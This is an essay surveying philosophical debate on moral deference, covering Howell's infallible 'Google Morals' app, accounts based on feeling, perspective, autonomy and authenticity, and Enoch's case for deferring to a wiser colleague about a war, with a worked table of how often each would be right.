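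## A search engine for moral answers: what reliance does to character, feeling and autonomy

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app called Google Morals that gives the correct answer when a user types in a moral question, such as whether the pleasure of eating a steak justifies the animal's suffering. Howell thinks there would be something wrong with relying on the app, even though its answers are correct. By contrast, nobody thinks less of someone for using Google Maps to find a restaurant in a city she doesn't know well.

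Google Morals never makes mistakes, and its users know this. Unlike Peter with his housemates, or people who ask a chatbot moral questions, they don't have to work out whether their source is reliable. So if something is wrong with relying on the app, it can't be that the app might mislead them or that they can't tell whether to believe it.

Howell looks for the problem in the user rather than in what she does. Someone who can't answer a moral question herself should usually ask, because otherwise she may do something wrong. But it might still have been better if she hadn't needed to ask. Similarly, a person who has only a flathead screwdriver may be right to use it, even though a Phillips would have been better.

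The user lacks understanding, as Hills said of Eleanor, but Howell thinks this is only part of the problem. He describes Urkel, who has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions. Urkel asks the app whether it is bad to cause unnecessary pain and whether one should hang an innocent man to prevent a riot, then reasons flawlessly from the answers. Howell contrasts him with Ursula, who has no theories and is bad at explaining herself, but reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it. Urkel understands more than Ursula, but Howell finds something admirable in her that Urkel lacks.

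### A belief that doesn't fit the person

Suppose Nora earns a good salary and wonders whether she ought to give a tenth of it to people in extreme poverty. She knows all the relevant facts, including what the money would do, but she can't decide. She asks Google Morals, gets the answer that she ought to, and sets up a monthly payment.

Howell would say that Nora's new belief is isolated from her moral character. His view of character is roughly Aristotle's, and he follows Julia Annas in explaining it. A generous person is reliably disposed to give when she should, is glad to do it, and believes that it is right, and each of these strengthens the others. The app has given Nora only the belief, so she might make every payment on time and resent every one. Her payments do show one virtue, because she wants to do what is right and took the trouble to find out what that was, but they don't show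 that she is generous.

The belief may also be isolated from her other beliefs. People usually settle moral questions by adjusting their principles and their judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Since Nora doesn't know why she should give a tenth, she doesn't know whether the same reason rules out the expensive school she has chosen for her son. She would notice a flat contradiction between two of her beliefs, but she could easily miss a conflict like this.

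How isolated Nora's belief is depends on what she needed to ask. Howell describes someone who asks a priest whether to lie to his parents when they ask if they were good parents. He already believes that lying is wrong and that he must honour his parents, and he wants the priest to weigh the two, so the answer will fit fairly well with his values. Nora's question is similar if she cares about strangers and just can't weigh their needs against her own plans. But if she had to ask whether the suffering of strangers matters at all, the answer would connect with very little in her. Howell thinks that needing to ask such a question already shows that something is wrong with a person, unlike needing to ask the way from New York to Boston.

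One objection is that this makes feelings too important. Kant imagined a man so weighed down by sorrow that he no longer feels sympathy, but who still helps people out of duty. Kant thought this man's action had genuine moral worth. Howell can agree, because he claims only that the man would be better off if he also felt sympathy, partly because he would then help more reliably. Kant later wrote that we have an indirect duty to cultivate compassion.

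Fileva's more damaging objection is that even if a perfectly wise and virtuous person wouldn't get her moral beliefs from an app, it could still be appropriate for the rest of us to do so. A perfectly wise person wouldn't rely on an unexplained gut feeling either, but, as Lewis pointed out, nobody objects when people do that.

Howell could reply that a gut feeling is at least connected to the rest of a person's character, even if she can't explain it. That is a real difference between Nora and someone who simply feels that she should give. But Fileva asks why people presume that one shouldn't defer, and Howell says only that a person who defers is less than ideal. Most of us are less than ideal in many ways that we aren't expected to justify.

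Howell also counts a belief as deferential only while the other person's belief *sustains* it. Nora would therefore stop deferring if she came to see the reasons for herself, as Eleanor did after her weeks of reflection. This makes it almost true by definition that deferential beliefs are isolated, but it doesn't show that Nora's belief will stay isolated for long after she asks the app.

### Knowing it without feeling it

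Fletcher thinks the oddness of moral deference has to do with the feelings that accompany moral judgements, such as anger, blame, guilt and resentment. He argues that these feelings are at least difficult to form solely on somebody's word. If a friend tells you only that Colin is admirable, you may believe her and even know that he is, but you won't admire him, because you don't know what there is to admire. You also won't easily give up a feeling you already have on somebody's word. If you find a food disgusting, it won't stop disgusting you just because an expert critic says it is delicious.

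Fletcher explains this with three features of moral feelings. They respond to particular things about a person or an action, so we need to know what those things are. They also seem justified to us unless we have evidence that they aren't. And we have less rational control over them than over our beliefs, so people can go on feeling guilty after deciding they did nothing wrong.

This is a problem for different reasons on different theories of moral judgement. On some theories, a moral judgement consists at least partly of a feeling, so if Nora feels nothing, she hasn't fully judged that she ought to give. On another theory, which is compatible with moral realism, judging an action wrong means believing that a feeling such as blame would be a fitting response to it. Nora could form that belief on the app's word, but she would then think she deserved blame for keeping all her money while being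 unable to blame herself for it.

This account is attractive partly because it also covers deference about beauty and about what is good for oneself, such as taking a doctor's word that your life would go better if you gave up athletic achievement for slightly better health. Fletcher thinks that in each case the judgement is closely connected to a response that we can't easily produce on request. His account also explains why people so rarely defer on purely moral questions. It is hard to believe that they all avoid it to protect their moral understanding.

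But people can lack the appropriate feelings without having deferred to anyone. Fileva mentions someone who judges, for good reasons, that a calamity in a distant country is terrible, but isn't upset by it. We might wish she were, but we don't fault how she reached her judgement. Fletcher accepts such cases, and gives the example of a person who convinces himself that eating meat is wrong but can't blame people who eat it. He never claimed that people lack the feelings only when they defer. Deference may be a more common cause, but then a person who defers differs only in degree from one who reasons coldly, and people seem to treat the two quite differently.

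### Advice that changes how things look

Sliwa, in *Changing Minds and Hearts*, argues that moral testimony can change feelings after all. She first sets out the argument that she wants to reject:

1. People who don't know the answer to a moral question are generally ignorant because they aren't emotionally attuned to what matters in the situation.
2. Moral testimony can give them the knowledge.
3. It can't make them emotionally attuned.
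4. Someone who has the knowledge without being attuned is alienated from her own judgement.
5. So relying on moral testimony leaves people alienated.

The argument depends on its first step. A medicine that cures your toothache but not your backache is still a good medicine, and moral testimony would likewise be no worse for curing ignorance while leaving a person's feelings as they were. The argument has force only if Nora didn't know what to do *because* she was unmoved, since the app would then have treated a symptom and not its cause.

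Sliwa rejects the third step. In one of her examples, Chiara and a senior colleague disagree about some details of a project they are working on together. At a meeting, he presents his own opinion as their agreed view. When she cautiously objects, he snaps at her and accuses her of not knowing what she wants. Nobody says anything. Afterwards Chiara is embarrassed and keeps wondering whether she chose the wrong moment or tone. A friend tells her that her colleague threw a tantrum, that it must have been mortifying for him, and that at least he didn't throw himself on the floor.

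If Chiara accepts this, she stops going over her own behaviour and starts to notice his. The silence may now seem like embarrassment on his behalf rather than a rebuke to her. She may even find the incident funny. Sliwa says the friend has given Chiara a new perspective, a concept Sliwa takes mainly from Elisabeth Camp. A perspective is a set of dispositions to notice certain things, treat certain things as important, use certain concepts and comparisons, and have certain feelings. Sliwa calls testimony that passes on a moral perspective "hermeneutical advice", meaning advice that helps someone make sense of her situation.

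This can be testimony even though the friend is mostly taking it for granted that the outburst was childish, rather than arguing for it. Sliwa points out that people learn things this way all the time. If I say I have to pick up my kid from daycare, I have told you that I have a kid, although that wasn't my point. A perspective isn't true or false, so the friend can't vouch for its truth, but Sliwa replies that it can be apt, meaning roughly that it puts the hearer in a position to learn moral facts she would otherwise miss. The friend claims to know which perspective is apt, and Chiara can challenge that claim, for example by saying that someone who has worked from home for years knows nothing about how colleagues should behave.

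Fletcher can accept most of this. His claim is about people who rely on a bare verdict, and he says that testimony can prompt someone to look again and feel differently. Once Chiara sees her colleague's outburst as a tantrum, she probably doesn't need her friend's word to find it ridiculous. She may no longer be deferring in Howell's sense. Sliwa would say that Chiara still depends on her friend, because she trusts the friend to know how to make sense of what happened. Sliwa's view is most plausible at the beginning, when the new perspective feels strange and Chiara tries it out only because of who suggested it.

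Sliwa does show that when advice leaves a person unmoved, the advice may be at fault. She says that Eleanor's friend gave poor advice by telling her only that eating meat is wrong, which merely answers a yes-or-no question. Google Morals, as Howell describes it, gives Nora the same kind of answer. A better app might prompt her to imagine that a family on her street couldn't afford medicine for a sick child, and point out that she would help them without wondering whether she had to. Nora might then feel quite differently about her monthly payment.

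Advice of this kind is also riskier when the adviser can be wrong. Sliwa notes that perspectives can hide things as well as reveal them. Her example is a woman who tries to think of a sexual assault as "bad sex" and tells herself that she is overreacting. A mistaken perspective is harder to correct than a mistaken verdict that someone has merely accepted, because the perspective can keep her from noticing the evidence against it.

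### Disapproving on someone's word

Wodak (2021), in *Approving on the Basis of Moral and Aesthetic Testimony*, argues that a reliable person's bare verdict, with no description or explanation, can justify approval or disapproval. He has in mind fairly unspecific feelings. Approval involves a certain warmth towards a thing but is less demanding than aesthetic appreciation, just as disapproval is less demanding than blame.

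His argument compares several cases. In one, Wei, whom you know to be highly reliable, tells you she saw someone do something wrong, and you disapprove of whatever it was. In another, Xiao, who is just as reliable, tells you only that he saw someone do something, and you disapprove of that. You seem to have less reason to disapprove in Xiao's case than in Wei's. The only difference is that Wei said the act was wrong, so her testimony must have given you some reason to disapprove.

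Wodak then argues that this reason to disapprove can be strong. If Ying says the same thing as Wei but is less reliable, you have less reason to disapprove. If Zhao is extremely reliable and says that the act was evil and monstrous, you have more. People who see an act often disapprove of it after a moment's thought, and we usually consider them justified. It would be strange if Zhao's word could never give you as good a reason as a quick look at the act.

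A critic might compare disapproval with laughter. Suppose Scar tells Shenzi a good joke, and she laughs. Shenzi then tells Banzai only that Scar said something funny, and Banzai laughs too. Banzai's laughter isn't reasonable, however good Shenzi's judgement of jokes is. Wodak agrees, but he doesn't think his method implies that it is reasonable. Suppose Ed laughs after hearing only that Scar said *something*. Wodak has no sense that Ed has less reason to laugh than Banzai, but he does sense a difference of this kind between Xiao and Wei.

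So the argument depends on whether disapproval differs from laughter in this way, and it probably does. If a friend with excellent judgement told you that a new neighbour had once done something monstrous, you would probably feel uncomfortable shaking his hand, and this wouldn't be unreasonable. But you wouldn't know whether to be angry, disgusted or frightened until you knew what he had done. Wodak and Fletcher therefore disagree less than they seem to. On the app's word, Nora can reasonably disapprove of having kept all her money, but it would be much harder for her to feel guilty about it.

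### Making up one's own mind

Perhaps Nora went wrong by not making up her own mind. Julia Driver connected unease about moral deference with autonomy in 2006. In exploring how that argument might go, Fileva distinguishes autonomy in forming moral beliefs from autonomy in deciding what to do. A soldier who obeys an order he thinks is wrong gives up some autonomy in acting, but he may still be judging for himself. Nora seems to have the opposite problem, since she decided for herself to set up the payment but took the judgement behind it from the app.

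Howell doubts that she has lost any autonomy, since nobody made her ask and she was still free to ignore the answer. Fileva adopts a similar reply, suggested by Hallvard Lillehammer and Linda Zagzebski. Someone who defers gives up at most *direct* autonomy, which she would exercise by answering the question herself. She still exercises indirect autonomy in choosing whom to trust.

Anyone who criticises Nora on grounds of autonomy therefore has to explain why direct autonomy is so important in ethics. People give it up whenever they let a friend work out the tip, and nobody minds. Nora is still responsible for what she does with the app's answer, so it isn't enough to say that morality is special because it concerns free and responsible agents. Fileva offers the comparison of a parent who takes a sick child to a holistic healer instead of a physician. The parent has deferred to the healer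 but is still responsible for the child's health.

Fileva also says that people who trust their own intuitions without knowing the reasons behind them have only indirect autonomy, because they are deferring to those intuitions. This is less convincing. If Nora has a strong feeling that she should give, it seems strange to say that she defers to it as if it were another person's advice, because the feeling is hers in a way that the app's answer isn't.

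### Beliefs of one's own

Andreas Mogensen gave an explanation along these lines in 2017. According to Fileva, he holds that moral judgements based on testimony seem problematic because they aren't authentic. The idea is that we expect a person's moral beliefs to show who she really is. We don't expect this of her belief about the capital of Peru, so it doesn't matter if she looks that up. An intuition she can't explain may still express who she is, so authenticity also explains why relying on an intuition seems more acceptable than relying on an app.

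Authenticity can explain a strange case of Howell's better than autonomy can. A man has amnesia and finds out that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie. He should obviously believe it again. But suppose he has forgotten his moral values too, and discovers that he used to think abortion was wrong. It seems odd for him to readopt that belief just because he once held it. He wouldn't be depending on anybody else's judgement, so it is difficult to say that he would be giving up his autonomy to someone. But the belief no longer expresses anything about him. (Howell explains the case in terms of character. The belief fitted the rest of the man's character before, but it doesn't now.)

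Fileva rejects this explanation because moral values easily outweigh authenticity. We don't think a cruel man should stay cruel to be true to himself. If people could maximise their chances of getting moral questions right by always deferring, as they could with Google Morals, authenticity would be a poor reason not to defer, and an especially poor reason for Nora to let somebody go without medicine.

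Mogensen could agree with much of this. The title of his article refers to "the uncertain value of authenticity", and Fileva notes that he set out to explain why people are uneasy about moral deference, not to settle whether it would be best to discourage it. If people are uneasy because they care about authenticity more than it deserves, then Mogensen's explanation is correct and Nora should still follow the app's advice. Experiments can investigate whether the unease comes from caring about authenticity. Fileva's objection shows that authenticity is a weak reason against deferring, but people may still be moved by it.

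### From one question to a lifetime

Nora has asked only one question, so little of this seems to matter in her case. Her character consists of thousands of beliefs, feelings and habits, and one belief taken on testimony won't change it much. She can still make up her own mind about everything else. Fletcher's explanation applies to her most clearly, since even a single answer can leave someone unmoved, but that matters less than getting an important question right.

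Howell also describes Gary the Googler, who looks up every moral question he can on Google Morals and follows its answers. Gary has moral intuitions, but he doesn't trust them. He lacks the patience for moral theory, and he fears that if he studied it, he might make a subtle mistake and become confidently wrong.

Gary never applied for the job of moral thinker, which weakens the objection that he isn't doing it. We would be alarmed by a surgeon who brought a textbook to an operation, and we wouldn't think much of him as a surgeon even if he followed it perfectly. But Howell imagines Gary saying, "If that is my job, I hereby quit." A surgeon who doubted his own competence and resigned would be acting responsibly. Gary can't stop acting, so he makes sure that he acts correctly. Howell admits that this is quite a reflective position, but he still thinks that something is wrong with Gary.

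Character best explains what that is. Howell compares virtues to skills, which people have to practise. A tennis player who did whatever a coach said through an earpiece might win the point, but the shot wouldn't show her own skill. After forty years with the app, Gary has told the truth thousands of times, each time because he had looked up what to do. He may have no more honesty of his own than when he started. Virtue, unlike skill, also depends on what a person prefers to do. Someone can be a brilliant tennis player and prefer shopping, but a person who would rather shop than save a drowning child isn't virtuous, however good she is at saving children.

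Howell also worries that people who defer will behave inconsistently, which makes them hard to trust. This worry is weaker for Gary than for someone with fallible advisers, because the app's answers are all correct and so presumably don't conflict. He is more likely to go wrong when he doesn't ask. Howell mentions in a note that Gary needs a fairly sophisticated moral sense just to recognise a moral question. If he doesn't notice that his joke has humiliated a colleague, he won't think to ask whether he should apologise.

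The difference between Nora and Gary supports Covaci's suggestion that opponents of moral deference should focus on *recurrent* deference instead of single acts. Harmless cases like Nora's then wouldn't refute them. The suggestion also fits Howell's account, because character develops through what people do repeatedly. But frequency can't be all that matters. Someone like Peter might defer hundreds of times about sexism while thinking for himself about everything else. He would lose much less than Gary, and he might gradually learn to see what his housemates see.

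### If everybody used it

Fileva objects that all of these explanations look only at the individual and her beliefs. She attributes the unease to what she calls collective moral governance. In Western societies, at least, people expect every adult without a serious impairment to help work out what is right, much as they expect citizens to take part in politics. They expect intuitions as well as arguments, because if many people find a conclusion hard to accept, that is some evidence that it is mistaken. So people discourage one another from giving "Beth said so" as their reason for calling a war just. They don't discourage such deference in physics, because they don't think consulting everybody would teach them more about it.

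This explains why cold reasoning and unexplained intuitions both seem more acceptable than deference. In either case, a person contributes a judgement of her own, while Gary contributes none. But the explanation fits less easily with Howell's man with amnesia, who would be relying only on himself. Fileva could say that he isn't contributing a judgement either, since he would only be repeating one he made before.

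Some societies don't expect this of their members. Fileva mentions religious communities whose members consult a holy book or the Pope, and traditional ones that defer to their elders. Plato thought philosophers reasoned better about morality than other people did. The conservative philosopher John Kekes has argued that there are moral authorities, just as there are in medicine and music, and that people can live well by deferring to them.

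One of Fileva's two replies to Kekes is about dignity. Some people would be born into such a society, and would have to defer even when they thought the authority was wrong. Even those who chose it might regret it. She quotes Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, who spent his life trusting the judgement of his employer, Lord Darlington. Darlington turned out to be badly mistaken, and Stevens reflects that he can't even say he made his own mistakes.

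Her other reply, which she considers more important, is that society would be more likely to get things wrong. The authority might be selfish, and even a very wise person can't properly take account of everyone's point of view. People have a better chance of finding the truth if they are in the habit of consulting everybody.

This is a good argument against relying on Lord Darlington, but it doesn't work against Google Morals. If a whole society used an app that was always right, consulting everyone as well couldn't make its answers more accurate. Fileva objected that authenticity can't explain why people wouldn't always defer if that were the best way to get things right, and her own account faces a similar difficulty. She could answer that people bring their ordinary habits to the thought experiment. They have learned to expect everyone to take part, and they still expect it when told that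 the app is infallible. That may well explain why they feel uneasy, but it doesn't give them a reason not to use the app.

People's own judgement is still useful, because the app answers only the questions they ask. Users in a society that had always kept slaves might ask how severely they could punish a slave who ran away, and the app would correctly answer that they may not punish him at all. Some might be shocked and ask why. But people who had long ago stopped thinking about moral questions might just follow the answer and ask nothing further. Somebody would have to feel that something was wrong with owning people before anyone asked whether it was permissible.

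## Deciding whether to support a war: when a friend's judgement is better than one's own

Many people know somebody whose judgement on some moral subject is better than their own. Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, uses himself as an example. He is Israeli, and when fighting breaks out, he quickly gets caught up in the national mood. Weeks later, he regrets his first reaction. His colleague Alon is critical from the start, and usually reaches within days the view that Enoch reaches only after several weeks.

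Now Enoch has to form an opinion about a new conflict, perhaps because he is about to vote. Suppose he feels that the war is just, and Alon tells him it isn't. They know the same facts about how the war began and whom it is likely to kill, so if Enoch believes Alon, his deference is pure. Enoch has often come round to Alon's view, which gives him the kind of evidence about Alon that Peter could collect about his housemates. In Knutzen's retelling of the case in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Enoch thinks he has most reason to take Alon's word, especially if he must act on his opinion.

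### The argument from moral risk

Enoch treats this as a question about what to do when one is uncertain. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Other things being equal, people have a duty to minimise their risk of acting wrongly.
2. Enoch has good reason to think that Alon is more likely than he is to be right about the war.
3. So Enoch is more likely to act wrongly if he follows his own judgement than if he follows Alon's.
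4. If he supports an unjust war, the people who suffer for it will mostly be other people.
5. What he would gain by following his own judgement mainly concerns his own moral standing, such as the credit for having worked the question out. This doesn't justify exposing other people to a higher risk that he will wrong them.
6. So he ought to defer to Alon.

In a summary of the argument, *Moral deference*, Enoch concludes that deferring is sometimes not only permissible but admirable, and even a duty.

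Step 5 is hard to reject, though a pessimist will probably object to it. Suppose two people could drive a school bus down an icy mountain road, and the worse driver insists on driving because he wants to improve. The practice would help him, but the children's parents wouldn't accept that as a reason to let him drive.

Someone might doubt step 4 instead, since one vote hardly ever decides an election. But Enoch may also argue for the war, give money to it or serve in it. And the benefit of making up his own mind about one vote is presumably small too.

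### How often Alon would be right

Suppose that Enoch gets 70 wars in 100 right and Alon gets 90 right, and that their mistakes are independent, so that Alon is no more likely to be wrong about a war when Enoch is. They will both be right about 63 wars and both wrong about 3. They will disagree about the other 34, and Alon will be right about 27 of those, or 79 per cent. By always siding with Alon, Enoch would correct 27 of his mistakes and make 7 new ones, so he would be wrong 10 times instead of 30.

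Their mistakes probably aren't independent, because they live in the same country and read the same newspapers. But Alon will still be right in most of their disagreements. If they both get *x* wars wrong, Enoch alone is wrong about 30 − *x* wars, and Alon alone about 10 − *x*. Whatever *x* is, Alon is right in 20 more of their disagreements than Enoch is.

| Wars both get wrong | Wars they disagree about | Alon is right about | Alon's share |
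|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| 3 (independent mistakes) | 34 | 27 | 79% |
| 6 | 28 | 24 | 86% |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 100% |

So the more their mistakes overlap, the larger the share of their disagreements in which Alon is right. The same reasoning works for any two people answering yes-or-no questions, as long as one is right more often overall.

These are averages, but Enoch also knows that he supports wars too readily. Suppose that half of the 100 wars were just, and that all 30 of his mistakes were wars he wrongly supported. Then he opposed only 20 wars, and he was right every time. So if he opposes a war that Alon supports, he should trust his own judgement. His record gives him a reason to defer to Alon when he supports a war and Alon doesn't, which is the situation he is in now.

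### What still seems wrong

Enoch agrees that there really is something fishy about moral deference. Like Fletcher, he explains it by the feelings that go with moral judgements. These feelings are usually about the particular things that make an action right or wrong, and philosophers call them *de re*. Alon, for example, is horrified that a bomb has killed a family in their home. If Enoch only takes Alon's word that the war is unjust, Enoch may be dismayed that his country is doing something wrong, whatever it is. That feeling is *de dicto*, and it seems a poor substitute for Alon's.

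According to Fileva, Enoch explains the asymmetry by saying that we don't expect people to have an appropriate emotional response to non-moral matters, such as the location of a stadium. She objects, as she does to Fletcher, that we also accept coldly reasoned moral judgements.

Enoch also thinks that people are uneasy about relying on any *opaque* evidence in ethics, not only testimony. Opaque evidence is, roughly, evidence that something is wrong which doesn't reveal what is wrong with it. Suppose a newspaper has supported ten wars, all of which Enoch now regards as unjust. When it supports an eleventh, he has some evidence that this war is unjust too. It would be odd for him to oppose the war on that basis, even though nobody has told him that it is wrong. This supports Enoch's diagnosis, because an explanation that covered only testimony wouldn't account for the oddness in this case.

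None of this gives Enoch much reason to reject Alon's opinion. Enoch doesn't have the right feelings about the war now, and if he refused to listen, he would keep his enthusiasm and also vote for the war. Even if deferring made his feelings a little worse, it would be strangely self-absorbed to care more about that than about whether he was helping to kill people unjustly.

### Lewis's trilemma

Optimists often argue from cases in which taking moral advice seems fine, such as Sliwa's couple planning their wedding. In another of her cases, a journalist is about to travel to a dangerous conflict zone. If she tells her family where she is going, they will be extremely worried, but if she evades their questions, she may be lying. She can't decide, so she asks a friend. If nothing is wrong with deferring in cases like these, pessimism seems false.

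Lewis (2019), in *A defense of the very idea of moral deference pessimism*, replies that optimists can fill in the details in three ways, and that none of them refutes pessimism. Applied to Enoch, they are:

- Enoch treats Alon's opinion as a piece of evidence and weighs it against everything else he knows. Then he isn't deferring in the sense that bothers pessimists, who object to forming an outright belief solely on someone's word and keeping it indefinitely.
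- Enoch relies on Alon alone because he has a practical decision to make. Then he has a reason not to defer, but the high stakes or the shortage of time can outweigh it.
- Enoch already sees the reasons for and against the war, and relies on Alon to weigh them. If he believes the result outright, on Alon's word alone, and will go on believing it until something makes him stop, Lewis finds this as troubling as what Eleanor did.

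Lewis adds that people under pressure can *accept* a claim without believing it. Enoch could vote on the working assumption that the war is unjust, and form a belief later.

The first reply saves pessimism, but it doesn't change what Enoch should do. If he weighs Alon's opinion against his own properly, he should be about 79 per cent confident that Alon is right, and vote with him. Someone who simply deferred might mistakenly be 90 per cent confident, but he would vote the same way. And once Enoch discounts his own opinion because he knows how it arises, he has little left to weigh against Alon's.

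The second reply makes pessimism difficult to test. Lewis says a real counterexample would be a case of deference that isn't off-putting even though nothing outweighs the reason against it, and he knows of none. But he includes being "just uncertain of what to do" among the circumstances that can defeat this reason, and nearly everyone who asks for moral advice is uncertain. He says such people should usually treat the advice as evidence, or accept it without believing it, but someone who had no idea what to do would have nothing to weigh the advice against.

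Lewis also answers philosophers who think the unease has nothing to do with morality. Sliwa, for example, attributes it to controversy, but Lewis points out that a question can be controversial in one group and not in another. Evolution is controversial among evangelical Christians but not among biologists, and nobody minds if you take a biologist's word for it. Lewis suspects that the vast majority of moral philosophers think birth control and gambling are normally permissible, and he thinks it would still be troubling to believe this solely because they say so.

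Others suggest that a person who defers is just lucky if she chooses an adviser who is right. In reply, Lewis describes Andy, who wonders whether euthanasia is permissible. Andy has investigated many earlier questions for himself, and each time he came to agree with Susan, a moral philosopher. This time he takes her word. Lewis thinks that Andy gains knowledge, but that his deference is still off-putting.

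Davia and Palmira's explanation was that it is never reasonable to defer completely to a peer. Lewis asks us to imagine ten peers, nine of whom tell the tenth that he is wrong. If they formed their opinions independently, the nine are more likely to be right, but Lewis thinks it would still be off-putting for the tenth to defer to them. This is hard to take seriously as advice, because if each of the ten is right 70 per cent of the time, the odds are nearly 900 to 1 that the nine are right. The tenth man may well feel uneasy about giving in, but he would be foolish to act on his own opinion if anything important depended on it.

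Lewis may be right that the unease is really about morality, and that no combination of the rival explanations covers every case. Even then, it would be unclear how much weight the unease deserves. Andy's position is very similar to Enoch's, and anyone who isn't troubled by either has little reason to accept Lewis's view.

### Reasons that high stakes can outweigh

Fileva reports that Crisp takes pessimism to follow from the view that virtue requires practical wisdom. On this view, a fully virtuous person grasps both the right moral principles and how they apply to particular cases. Such a person would see for himself what is wrong with the war, as Alon does, so it is regrettable that Enoch has to ask. Fileva replies, as she does to Howell, that falling short of an ideal doesn't make it inappropriate to defer. Practical wisdom also seems likely to include knowing when your own judgement is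 poor, so it is fairly wise of Enoch to ask Alon, even if a wiser man might not need to.

Knutzen also defends a moderate pessimism, but he doesn't base it on virtue or understanding. Understanding is hard to achieve, he argues, and some people are more likely to achieve it than others. If it were the main reason not to defer, you would have less reason to think for yourself about torture than about meat, supposing torture is harder to understand. People with less education would also have less reason to think for themselves than philosophers do. Knutzen wants a reason that applies to almost everyone on almost every moral question, and he finds four:

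- We expect people to be able to justify their actions to one another. If someone asks Enoch why he opposes the war, "Alon told me it was unjust" isn't what they want to know.
- A society is more likely to correct its moral mistakes if many people think for themselves, as Fileva also argues. If everyone copies everyone else, a mistake can spread through the whole population.
- Moral rules bind everyone, and breaking them can have serious consequences. Knutzen imagines a society that ostracises people who don't hop on one foot at the bus stop. It would be troubling to live under such a rule without knowing why, and people who defer about morality are in a somewhat similar position.
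- People who fill in too much of their "moral map" by deferring get worse at reasoning about new cases.

These considerations all count more against continuing to depend on someone else's moral judgement than against deferring to it once. Knutzen thinks philosophers have paid too little attention to this difference. If you tell me that it would be wrong to hunt arctic foxes to extinction, I may reasonably believe you today. But it would be disappointing if, twenty years from now, I still believed it only because you had said so. It wouldn't be disappointing if I had relied on you all that time to know the colour of their coats.

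Like Fileva, Knutzen therefore accepts a presumption against moral deference that urgent, serious questions can override. He thinks that if you have to decide whether to turn off someone's life support, and have reason to think somebody else would decide better, you should defer. He allows that Enoch may have most reason to defer about the war too.

His point about independent thinking could be a more serious challenge to Enoch than he makes it. If nine people are each right 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote among them will be right slightly more than 90 per cent of the time. That makes the group about as reliable as Alon, and with 101 such people the majority would almost never be wrong. But if they all copied Alon, they would be right only 90 per cent of the time, however many there were. So although each voter is more likely to be right if he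 defers, the country could be more likely to fight an unjust war if all of them defer.

This argument depends heavily on the voters' mistakes being independent, and in Enoch's case they aren't. The enthusiasm that misleads him misleads many other voters in the same direction, so their votes don't cancel out his mistake. The argument would work better for a question on which people make mistakes for many different reasons.

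### Nothing to excuse

Moderate pessimists think Enoch does something slightly regrettable for a good reason. Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, thinks there is nothing to regret about deferring in the most basic kind of case. In his example, the narrator's poor cousin is coming to town for a job interview and asks to stay with him. The narrator has a baby and a tiny flat with no spare couch. He could let the cousin sleep on the floor, pay for a modest hotel, or ask a friend with a larger place to help. He has no idea whether generosity requires him to pay for the hotel, which would be a strain.

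The narrator asks Gina, whom he knows to be a very reliable judge of what generosity requires. She says that paying would be excessive, and that he should offer the friend's couch, and his own floor as well, so that the cousin doesn't feel unwanted. He believes her because she is reliable, but he still doesn't see why she is right.

Sreenivasan agrees that it would be better if he understood. But if he can't, his options are to defer to Gina, guess, or do nothing, and none of them will improve his understanding. So the value of understanding gives him no reason to prefer guessing or doing nothing to deferring. Enoch had also noticed that a person in this position has already lost whatever deferring is supposed to take from him, but Sreenivasan goes further and concludes that no objection to deferring remains, not even one that a stronger reason outweighs.

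The example may be the counterexample Lewis was looking for. Nobody's life is at stake, the narrator has time to think, and he seems to do nothing wrong. Lewis could reply that the narrator's inability to work out the answer defeats his reason not to defer. But Lewis would then have to explain why we should think the narrator had that reason in the first place.

Sreenivasan also considers a version in which the narrator could work out the answer himself, and would do best to. Deferring to Gina would then be a mistake, but guessing would be the same mistake, so Sreenivasan says that the fault lies in not working it out rather than in deferring. This is less convincing, because deferring may have a later effect that guessing doesn't. *Moral deference and morally worthy attitudes* claims, much as Callahan does, that deferring strongly disposes people not to try to acquire the moral sensitivity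 they lack.

Some philosophers would say that there can't be anyone like Gina or Alon, because every normal adult is equally able to discover moral truths. Sreenivasan answers that some adults can still have learned more than others. Everyone thinks that children should defer to their elders about morality, and children don't catch up with their parents on the day they become adults, so some adults must know more than others. He adds that very few people are reliable about all of morality, but Gina only has to be reliable about generosity, and Alon about wars.

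If the vote is tomorrow, Enoch's case is close to Sreenivasan's basic one. It usually takes Enoch weeks to see what Alon sees, and since he can't gain that understanding in time, it gives him no reason to reject Alon's word. Most of Knutzen's considerations don't give him one either. Enoch can't justify his vote well to others tomorrow whichever way he votes, and he can work on his moral reasoning afterwards. Independent thinking is the exception, because he can cast an independent vote even if he can't cast a well-informed one. Sreenivasan's argument therefore doesn't remove that reason, but the reason is weak here because so many other voters share Enoch's bias.

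### What each of them would do

They would probably all vote the same way. Enoch and Sreenivasan would vote with Alon. Knutzen, Lewis and Crisp could do so too, because they accept that other considerations can outweigh the reason not to defer, and Fileva gives the justness of a war as an example of a question important enough to overturn her presumption against deference. Knutzen and Sreenivasan would still disagree about how Enoch should feel afterwards. Knutzen would expect him to feel some unease, as people do when they have had to cause a justified harm, while Sreenivasan would accept, at most, regret at being in such a situation.

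Moderate pessimists want Enoch to go on thinking about the war until he no longer needs Alon's word, and optimists have reasons to want this too. There may be another war, and Alon may be abroad when it starts or be killed in it. If Enoch learns to see sooner what Alon sees, he will be less likely to do wrong when he has nobody to ask. Knutzen doesn't insist that Enoch keep thinking about it whatever the circumstances, because he accepts that people sometimes have more important things to do.

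They do disagree in practice about smaller matters. Suppose Enoch wonders whether it would be wrong to skip a colleague's farewell party to finish some work. He is right about such questions 88 per cent of the time and Alon is right 90 per cent of the time, and Alon answers messages within a minute. Enoch's argument seems to imply that he should ask Alon and do what Alon says. Sreenivasan reads Enoch as holding that working out the answer yourself is never the best option if you are more likely to be right by deferring.

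Knutzen thinks this goes much too far, because people have to take reasonable care not to wrong others but don't have to live the morally safest life they can. He compares Enoch to a parent who knows that somebody else would raise her children slightly better but isn't obliged to hand them over. The comparison is reasonable for the party, but it wouldn't help someone who refused to defer about the war, because a mother who may raise her children imperfectly still has to take a doctor's word when one of them is seriously ill.

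Enoch could reply that his duty to minimise risk holds only when other things are equal, and that they aren't equal if asking takes trouble. But sending a message is hardly any trouble. If he may still decide about the party for himself, making up his own mind must have some value. He would then have to accept that moderate pessimists are right about at least that, although the value is far too small to matter when people may die.

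## A child told to help others: how instruction becomes a value of one's own

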